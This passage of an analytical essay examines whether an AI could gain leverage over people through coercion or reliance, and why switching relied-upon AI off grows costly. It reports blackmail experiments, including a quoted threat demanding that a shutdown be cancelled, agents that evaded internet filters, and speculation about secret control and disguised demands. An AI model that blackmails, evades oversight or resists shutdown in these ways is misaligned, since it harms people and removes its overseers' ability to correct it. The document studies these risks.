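Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key. Their threat is close to ideal because they name an exact sum, the damage has already begun, and they can carry out the threat by doing nothing. They can also prove that they hold the key by unlocking a sample file.

In May 2021, a gang called DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution for about five days, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, within a day or so of discovering the attack. Its chief executive later said the company paid because he didn't know how far the intruders had got or how long recovery would take. The criminals supplied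 a decryption tool, but it was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups.

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did more damage. The company, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, handled about 15 billion medical transactions a year, and pharmacies and hospitals across the United States could not process insurance claims without it. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 per cent of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth paid a gang called ALPHV $22 million, and its chief executive said he had done so to protect patients' data. The gang's leaders then disappeared with the money. The partner who had carried out the intrusion complained that he had not received his share and said he still had the data, and in April another gang demanded a further payment. UnitedHealth had to rebuild much of the system despite paying, and some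 services took months to return.

UnitedHealth said the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024. The $22 million ransom was 0.7 per cent of that. If the whole loss had still been preventable, paying would have made sense even if it lowered the chance of that loss by only one percentage point. By the time the company paid, most of the loss could no longer be prevented, so D, the loss still at stake, was much smaller than $3.1 billion, but probably still large compared with the ransom. The payment also shows how unreliable the criminals' assurance was.

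Control of an essential system therefore led large companies to pay, which is the best available evidence for premise 4. But they gave up only money, and not much for companies of their size.

Even a health service can refuse to pay a ransom. When criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's Health Service Executive in May 2021, hospitals cancelled many appointments, but the government declined to pay. Six days later the gang handed over the decryption key for free, while still threatening to publish patients' data. Recovery took about four months even with the key. Refusal has also become more common. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond, reported that 85 per cent of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 and only about 25 per cent in late 2024. Better backups probably explain part of the fall, since they let victims restore their systems without the attackers' key.

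### Why states get less from cyberattacks

Governments have far more resources than criminal gangs, but their cyberattacks have won few concessions. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, argue that cyberattacks alone are a weak tool of coercion and work better alongside other forms of national power. That year, Jensen, Valeriano and Maness reviewed states' cyber operations against their rivals between 2000 and 2014. According to the summary in The IT Law Wiki, disruption and espionage brought no observable short-term change in the target's behaviour. Concessions were rare and usually followed American operations, often ones that damaged the target's systems. In a later version of the researchers' data, which runs to 2016, only 11 of 272 operations (4 per cent) seem to have won even a temporary concession.

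That percentage covers all 272 operations, but 148 of them were espionage, and spies normally want to stay unnoticed and demand nothing. Even without the espionage cases, and assuming none of the concessions came from them, the success rate is only 9 per cent.

Ransomware probably does better mainly because it demands less. A company can pay $4.4 million and carry on as before, whereas a state that abandons a weapons programme or gives up territory loses something it may value more than a few days of electricity. States also tend to hide their part in an attack, which leaves the target unsure what it is supposed to do. Cyberattacks blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but Russia denied responsibility and made no public demand.

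States have trouble making credible threats, too. If a government describes the flaw it plans to exploit, its rival can repair it. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, by Borghard and Lonergan, adds that a suitable attack may not exist when a government wants one, and that its effects are uncertain. The paper uses these points to explain why cyber conflicts have not escalated, but they apply equally to threats. A ransomware gang avoids these problems because it attacks before it negotiates.

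*On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) draws lessons from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which falls between the two groups. The US government blamed North Korea, whose leader is assassinated in a comedy that Sony was about to release. The hackers destroyed data and leaked private emails, but Sony cancelled the cinema release only after they had threatened violence against cinemas and the large chains had refused to show the film. Within days, after public criticism, including from President Obama, Sony released it online and in several hundred cinemas. The threat of physical violence seems to have won a brief concession that the hack had not.

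An AI's success would depend heavily on what it demanded. A demand for money or a rented server would resemble ransomware, and some victims would pay. A demand that a government stop regulating AI, or hand over lasting power, would resemble the demands that states have mostly failed to win. The AI might do better than states if it could keep control of many essential systems at once for weeks, because that would raise D far above anything in these data.

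### Owners of chokepoints

Restricting a service may be easier for those who already have authority over it than for intruders. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study how governments use such authority. Economic networks tend to develop hubs that most traffic passes through, and a state whose laws bind the hubs can use them to watch what others do (the "panopticon effect") and to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). A chokepoint is a supplier or component that users can't get around. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

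Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international transfers. In 2012 the European Union, encouraged by the United States, required SWIFT to disconnect many Iranian banks. Most regained access in 2016 under the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The threat was credible because the penalty was already in effect, and the agreement assured Iran that complying would bring relief. But SWIFT was one part of a much larger set of sanctions, so nobody can say how much of Iran's concession it explains. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In the inequality, y turned out to be high, and Iran has since had less reason to trust a similar offer.

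In their second case, the internet, physical or technical access to a hub was not enough. The United States could oblige internet companies to supply information, which gave it the panopticon effect, but it lacked the chokepoint effect because it had no domestic institutions for making those companies cut off other countries.

Private owners can also restrict services. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy's access to email, Teams and its own stored data. The European Union had just sanctioned Nayara, which is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, but neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to act. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service after about a week. The refinery kept running, but at a reduced rate because the sanctions also frightened off shippers.

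The Nayara case shows that a single company on another continent can take away a tool that a large business uses every day, at a few hours' notice. It is modest evidence of leverage, because Microsoft demanded nothing and Nayara found a substitute for the most urgent part of what it had lost. Nayara could also go to court, and Microsoft had its own business in India to protect.

An AI that broke into such a platform would have no business to protect, but it would also lack the owner's authority. SWIFT's staff keep a bank disconnected when SWIFT itself has cut it off, but they would work to reconnect a bank that an intruder had cut off. An AI could use a chokepoint for long only if it kept the operators out, or persuaded or deceived them into enforcing the restriction. Farrell and Newman also report a liberal objection to their theory, that networks make everyone dependent on everyone else,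 so attackers harm themselves. They think this objection underrates the hubs' advantage, but it would still apply to an AI that ran on the cloud it was threatening to disable.

### Models that blackmailed an executive

Experiments can show whether current AI models would make a threat. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model worked at a fictional company, with access to email and instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

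Most of the models wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose him. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. iAfrica reports much lower rates for three models tested in adapted versions of the scenario, with 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3, 1 per cent for o4-mini and 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A response counted as blackmail only if another AI model judged it to be a threat and an automatic check found Kyle's address and threatening words in it.

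One message, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, ended with "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." That sentence contains a demand, a deadline and an assurance, so current models can evidently compose a complete threat without being instructed to. Kyle was fictional, and the experiment did not measure whether a real executive would give in. A real executive might have doubted the assurance, since the model would still have the information about the affair the next time he tried to replace it.

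The pressure on Kyle came from a secret, and he did not depend on the model for anything, so the experiment is evidence about motive and ordinary blackmail, and only indirectly about dependence. A related test has even less to do with leverage. In a scenario that Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Cancelling the alert removes an obstacle by letting the executive die, without pressuring anyone to give in.

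Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the emails described other decision-makers as unavailable and unwilling to change their minds. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

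The sharpest criticism of such experiments came from researchers at AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the experiments with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. It argues that a model in an elaborate fiction may simply be playing the part that the story suggests. On this view, the blackmail test shows that models can produce such behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in less contrived conditions.

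One result seems to count against the idea that the models recognised a test and did what they thought it called for. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested, eWeek reports. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so the same features of a run may have influenced both the conclusion and the behaviour.

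Anthropic's later research supports part of the criticism. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had hardly covered tool use. They think the model in the blackmail test fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how an AI behaves in such situations. The behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation makes the results less sinister, but an executive who received the blackmail email would face the same threat even if the model was imitating fiction.

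### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same scenario. The Next Web (2026) dates Haiku 4.5 to October 2025.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if developers train models on the test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. In their experiments, showing a model thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well and did better on broader tests. The later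 Claude models had no direct training on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of real improvement.

The improvement extends beyond Anthropic's models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the scenario with models from several developers, and they refused or hedged. But the test may have become too well known to measure the improvement, and the study recommends harder and less public scenarios.

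In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 scenarios set in seven industries, from finance to healthcare, and ran each 25 times on ten models. To make the scenarios more realistic, they left out urgent deadlines and let the models discover a threat and an opportunity for misconduct during routine tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took harmful actions in 0.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 4.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1 per cent. No model exceeded 1.3 per cent when the scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity. But Gemini 3.1 Pro took harmful actions in 34.5 per cent of runs when it had an opportunity and faced no threat.

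Zhang and colleagues' rates cover deception, sabotage, cheating on evaluations and several other kinds of misconduct. Coercion is only part of one category, so these are not blackmail rates. A GPT model graded the responses, although it agreed fairly well with a human expert on a sample of 105. The results do show that the tendency varies enormously between developers, so one company's success in training it away does little to protect a hospital that has bought another company's model.

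### Whether a threat would give the AI away

An AI that reveals itself to make a demand may face a united response. The pipeline case partly supports this objection. DarkSide caused a national emergency, and within about a week it announced that it had lost access to its servers and was closing. In June 2021, the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin paid in ransom. An AI that threatened a whole country's electricity could expect a stronger reaction, since governments would treat the threat as an attack on the state, and people who disagree about much else would have a common enemy.

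But the reaction to DarkSide did not stop the people behind it. The FBI later linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to DarkSide. ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare only two months after the FBI disrupted the group's websites.

Victims also don't always act together. Suppose an attacker threatens 100 hospitals separately and demands a concession that costs each one 20. In the table's starting case, each hospital does better by yielding, and together they lose 2,000. A joint effort to remove the attacker might cost 1,000, but no hospital would pay for it alone, and each concession encourages the attacker to continue. Governments can change this calculation by forbidding payment, which raises K for every victim. Britain announced plans in July 2025 to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The method fits Schelling's reasoning, because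 a victim who can't pay is a poor target. A ban could also do serious harm if a hospital has no other way to recover.

An AI would not have to reveal that it was an AI. Ransomware victims usually negotiate with strangers under false names, so an AI could pose as a gang or work through people it had paid or deceived into helping. This answers the objection well for demands that anyone might make, such as money, but much less well for demands that suggest who is making them. If a hospital received an anonymous message telling it to cancel the replacement of its triage system, the managers would quickly suspect the system itself.

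The AI could also use its control secretly. It might read the managers' emails to learn when they planned to replace it, as in Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, or delay a rival product's orders. People wouldn't organise against it because they wouldn't know what it was doing. This could be very dangerous, and the OpenAI agents that kept unauthorised internet access for weeks show that secret access can last. But secret control, like a disguised attack, gives an AI no leverage over people. It helps only with what the AI can do itself or trick people into doing. If the managers decided to switch it off for an unrelated reason, such as cost, it would have to stop them by deceiving them or openly threatening them.

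Neither reply fully answers the objection. Openly threatening a whole society looks like a poor strategy for any AI that people could still find and remove. Small anonymous demands and secret influence look more practical, though they achieve less at a time. An AI whose users would suffer if they removed it might not need to threaten anyone, because they would already have reasons to keep it running.

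## Why switching an AI off becomes more costly as people rely on it

The withdrawal cost of a system is the harm people suffer when they lose it, and this cost usually grows as they rely on the system more. In *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from MIRI, Duncan Sabien predicts that people will hand over control willingly, and he describes a route to catastrophe that depends on this growing cost. The essay is part of a series in which each piece represents only its author's views.

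### How useful systems become hard to remove

AI safety researchers used to argue about how strictly companies would isolate their most powerful models. They doubted that most would limit a model to a single text channel with trusted staff, but they assumed that nobody would be reckless enough to give one unrestricted access to the open internet. Instead, Sabien writes, companies let models run code with little oversight, and customers connect them to every tool and database they have, because this saves money and work. People also tend to give the most work to the best model they can get. If a future model is powerful enough to threaten humanity, he concludes, it will probably already be running much of the economy.

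This last step in the argument is weaker for a developer's newest model, which is usually its most capable but which hardly anyone outside the company relies on for a while. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026, for example, were doing tests or research for their developers, not working in banks or hospitals. The step holds better for models that have been on sale for a year or two, which may still be dangerous but are no longer the most powerful.

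Sabien then argues that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. He imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation, asks the AI to explain it and runs tests before buying anything. The other does whatever its AI recommends. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. He expects the same in other fields. Much of a superhuman AI's value would lie in plans that people can't understand, so a company that insisted on understanding every plan would have to give up the best ones.

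The example makes checking a waste of time by assuming that the AI is reliable. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software, and within a year it had merged with a competitor. So competition can also eliminate careless firms, but only when they bear the losses themselves. If one bank's AI caused a disaster for everybody, a more careful bank would suffer too, and it would have spent time on checks that didn't protect it. The argument seems right for disasters of that kind.

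Switching an AI off also becomes much more harmful once people get rid of the spare capacity they would need without it. In 2016 Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent, and Sabien observes that a gain like this soon becomes the minimum everyone expects. This need not amount to dependence, because as long as the old cooling equipment is in place, switching the AI off only raises the electricity bill. But if a company built its next data centre with smaller coolers because it needed less cooling with the AI running, switching the AI off could overheat the machines.

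In one of Sabien's examples, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Saving 100 was acceptable a year earlier, but now anyone who proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more patients die each week. He thinks it is never acceptable to go backwards in this way, so each new system quickly becomes too important to abandon.

People do sometimes stop using systems they rely on. In March 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and the American ban lasted 20 months. Airlines had hundreds of these aircraft in service, but they could fly other models or cancel flights. The crashes had also made the danger very hard to dispute. With a dangerous AI, there might not be such clear evidence until it was too late to act on it.

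Sabien doubts that governments would act together even if many experts agreed on the danger. If researchers discovered that turning off the internet for three days would prevent a catastrophe, he expects that organised opposition would appear at once, because no authority has the trust of both left and right, let alone of the West, Russia and China. There is also no clear boundary at which AI becomes dangerous, so some reasonable-sounding expert will always be willing to say that one more step is safe.

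### The blackout that Edison did not get

Sabien supports this with a story from 1931. He writes that when Thomas Edison died that October, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights.

*Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (Hoover, 1931) shows how dangerous it can be to switch off a system that people rely on. Hoover said he had looked into a suggestion to turn off the current at generating plants and found that it would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed electricity. He asked people to put out their own lights for one minute instead.

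Hoover did not mention two minutes or money. Both details appear in the magazine The New Atlantis, which takes them from Tom McNichol's book *AC/DC*. In that account, Edison's admirers made the proposal, and businesses and factory owners objected to the lost production. The essay is therefore right about the outcome but probably wrong that the idea came from the government.

Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. Within 49 years, Americans relied on electricity so heavily that President Hoover considered even a brief interruption deadly. But it was easy for him to refuse to cut the power in tribute to Edison, because the tribute would have saved no lives. The episode doesn't show what he would have done if leaving the power on had also been dangerous, and Sabien grants that honouring a pioneer is a weaker motive than defending against a real threat. Hoover also found a compromise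 in which the lamps went dark while the pumps and hospitals kept their power.

The essay illustrates the harm from longer interruptions with the North American blackout of 2003, which killed up to 90 people, and the Texas power failures of 2021, which killed about 700. The Texas figure is an outside estimate, and the state counted 246 deaths. Even with the lower figure, a politician who wanted to cut the power deliberately would have to justify the expected deaths beforehand.

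### Losing the skill to work without AI

If Sabien's hospital removed its AI, it might not return to saving 100 patients a week, because staff could have lost some of their skill in the meantime. If they saved only 80, removing the AI would mean 120 more deaths a week. The best-known evidence that staff can lose skill in this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

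*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The tool was active on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 60 patients in every 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

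The study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* and attracted a lot of criticism, mostly because it was observational and did not control what else changed when the AI arrived. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

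*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The two groups of patients differed, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones, which matter most, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But they concede that the large falls at the centres with the highest initial rates may partly reflect an unusually good period before the AI was introduced.

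In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also lower than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. But if the doctors had only come to rely on the tool, they should have done well when they had it, so something else may have changed, such as their workload.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their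 study as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

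| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is narrow enough to make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least on this measure. The evidence for the inexperienced doctors is weaker because they gained almost a year and a half of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also performed few examinations in the last phase.

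Both studies may be right. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the decline in Poland may have been mainly in small growths, since doctors there found advanced adenomas as often as before. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped completely. The effect may therefore be real but fade once the AI is gone. In that case, withdrawing the AI would do the most harm in the first days, when staff also have to cope with the disruption.

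Experiments outside medicine have had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. That is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so this looks more like a loss of motivation than a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that it does not yet establish a lasting loss of skill.

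Loss of skill could therefore plausibly make switching an AI off more disruptive as people rely on it, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts. A simpler and more serious problem is that an organisation may have dismissed the people who used to do the work, so they are no longer there to take over.

### How likely a disaster must be

A simple rule shows how a rising withdrawal cost affects the decision to switch an AI off. Let p be the probability that leaving it on leads to disaster, L the loss in that disaster and C the cost of withdrawal. People who compare average losses should switch the AI off if:

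**p × L > C**

The probability at which the two sides are equal is the threshold:

**p\* = C / L**

Suppose L, the loss from a disaster, is 1,000. If switching the AI off costs 10, people should do it as soon as the probability of disaster exceeds 1 per cent. If they have come to rely on the AI and switching it off costs 200, they should wait until the probability exceeds 20 per cent. The probability of disaster could therefore rise tenfold, from 1.5 to 15 per cent, while people came to rely on the AI, and the right decision would still change from switching it off to leaving it on.

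This assumes that switching off removes the whole danger. It may not, for example if the AI has copied itself elsewhere or if other companies run similar systems. If a shutdown removes only a fraction s of the risk, the threshold becomes:

**p\* = C / (s × L)**

| Cost of switching off | Shutdown removes all the risk | Half the risk | A tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
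| 200 | 20% | 40% | Never worth it |

In the last case the threshold would be 200 per cent, which no probability can reach. A harmful shutdown that will probably fail isn't worth attempting even if disaster is certain, unless it buys time for a better option.

The loss L may also grow with reliance, because an AI that controls more can do more damage. If L rises from 1,000 to 20,000 while C rises from 10 to 200, the threshold stays at 1 per cent. Reliance makes shutdown harder to justify only when C grows faster than L. Such faster growth is most plausible for the worst disasters, since human extinction would be just as bad whether or not hospitals used AI.

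For extinction, though, L is so large that the threshold would be tiny even with high withdrawal costs. Suppose a month without any AI cost 5 per cent of the world's output for that month, or about $0.5 trillion, and gave developers enough time to remove the danger. Valuing eight billion lives at only $1 million each gives a loss of $8,000 trillion, so the threshold is about 0.006 per cent. Anyone who took even a small risk of extinction seriously would accept the shutdown. High withdrawal costs alone therefore can't explain why people would fail to switch off an AI that might kill everyone.

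They could still fail because they disagree. Five advisers might put the probability of a lesser disaster at 2, 5, 10, 25 and 40 per cent. If the threshold for switching off is 1 per cent, all five recommend it, but if the threshold is 20 per cent, only two do, and the government has a split panel. This is close to the gridlock that Sabien predicts, and it can happen even if no one is foolish.

A hospital that gives up its AI also bears all the resulting losses, while most of the benefit of preventing a worldwide disaster goes to others. The hospital would suffer only a tiny part of such a disaster, so if it counts only its own losses, it will leave the AI on at almost any probability of disaster.

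### What happened when companies withdrew or paused AI

Stopping an AI can mean at least three different things, and they impose very different costs on users.

| What stops | Who loses most at first | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | The developer | OpenAI, August and September 2026 |
| One product | Its users, until they find another | GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026; Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
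| All AI services | Everyone who can no longer work without AI | None |

GPT-4o was the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when the company released GPT-5 and removed the older model. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warm manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

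Most of these users could switch to a newer model at once, so few of them strictly depended on GPT-4o. They still won a six-month delay. During that time, families and users sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. This comes fairly close to what Sabien fears, a product that stays in use because some people want it while others call it dangerous. But GPT-4o had become easier to withdraw by 2026 because nearly everyone had moved to something else, and this counts against his view.

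Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was unavailable for roughly 18 days during a suspension in 2026, much longer than most outages at Microsoft and Amazon. Customers could not just wait a few hours, but they could use rival companies' models. The suspension therefore tested only how well people manage without one model, rather than without any AI.

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The quick recovery is reassuring, but ChatGPT was only four months old, and few firms had reorganised their work around it. More Italians also began using tools that get around such blocks, which suggests that a ban may remove only part of the risk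 it is aimed at.

OpenAI's own pauses affected development. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised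 limits in internal tests. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it had apparently announced no restart by 7 October.

These decisions must have been expensive, and they are evidence against Sabien's prediction that AI companies would carry on while everyone else argued. But the loss was different from the one in his hospital example, because users had never had GPT-6.1 Astra and no patient relied on it. The pauses also did not bind anyone else, and Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

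Companies have shown that they can stop training and can withdraw a single product, at least when users have an alternative. Nobody has tried to switch off all AI services, even for a day. About a fifth of American firms use AI, but little is known about how many of them could still do the same work without it.

### A law that told developers to count the cost

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", stopping a model's training and every copy the developer controlled. When carrying out a shutdown, developers would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

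The clause required developers to consider the disruption a shutdown would cause (C in the decision rule). That is sensible, since an abrupt shutdown might stop a hospital's prescriptions. But the clause set no limit on how much weight to give this disruption, which would have counted for more as reliance grew. A developer reluctant to lose revenue could have cited it as a reason to wait. The bill's definition of a shutdown also left out copies outside the developer's control, such as downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

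Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the European Union's AI Act requires ways to deactivate high-risk systems safely, although they consider the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable. A system that stops in a safe state does less harm at the moment of shutdown, but people still have to do without the service afterwards.

### Replacing an AI or removing only part of it

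Customers who lose one model can often use another, and the quick changes in AI companies' market shares suggest that many businesses already switch. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a dangerous flaw in one developer's models may not exist in another's. If a hospital had to stop using its triage tool for safety reasons, a tool from another company might be available and safer.

Switching to a rival's model works less well when the withdrawn model has a large share of the market. If all of Anthropic's models were withdrawn, for example, and its share of usage matched its 40 per cent share of business spending, the remaining companies would have to handle about two thirds more work, and might not have enough computers for months. If the danger comes from a training method that every company uses, switching to a rival doesn't help, and the disruption approaches that of withdrawing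 AI altogether.

AI can also make it easier to switch systems. Sabien notes in passing in the MIRI essay that companies that replaced old software used to have to rebuild their systems and convert their data, and that AI now does more and more of that work. He uses this to explain why people move so readily to the newest model. It also weakens his claim that each system soon becomes too important to abandon, because the same ease lets people leave a model they distrust. But going back to working without AI is no easier, and a company would need an AI it trusted to manage the switch to another model.

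Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who hand decisions to an AI have not permanently lost control as long as they keep the right to decide and realistic ways of replacing the AI. Permanent loss of control therefore depends on whether people can still use those options, not on how much work the AI does.

A shutdown can also be selective, like Hoover's minute of darkness. Suppose the hospital group's triage tool has gained permission to issue prescriptions, and that switching it off entirely would cost 200. Withdrawing only that permission costs 20 and removes 60 per cent of the risk. If the probability of disaster is 10 per cent and L is again 1,000, the average losses are:

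- Leave everything on: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
- Withdraw the permission: 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 60
- Switch the tool off entirely: 200

Withdrawing one permission is better than either the first or the last option. A manager who considered only those two would leave the tool alone, because 100 is less than 200. Partial withdrawal is probably the best answer to Sabien, since his examples mostly offer a choice between keeping an AI and losing everything it does.

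Selective shutdown only works if people know which permissions carry the risk. When OpenAI withdrew its agents' credentials in July 2026, the agents soon regained forbidden internet access because nobody had fixed the underlying cause. A capable AI trying to keep running could also make selective shutdown harder by taking on so many small tasks that no one could tell which were safe to let it keep.

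## What AI systems still need from people

An AI that people rely on too heavily to switch off still runs on machines that people build, power and repair. Critics of the argument that human dependence creates a vulnerability reply that the AI depends on people too, so it would destroy itself if it wrecked society.

### The objection from mutual dependence

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), list what people would have to automate before an AI could do without them: mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, the laying of internet cables, and all the logistics in between. Until then, they argue, a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needs people as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. They consider mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners, far more likely than competition.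 They also think automating all this would take so long that people would have many chances to intervene.

*No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023) finds no evidence that anything except evolution can design a body that maintains itself, and concludes that an AI without such a body poses an existential risk of "precisely zero". It argues that, at worst, a program would go rogue and people would shut it down.

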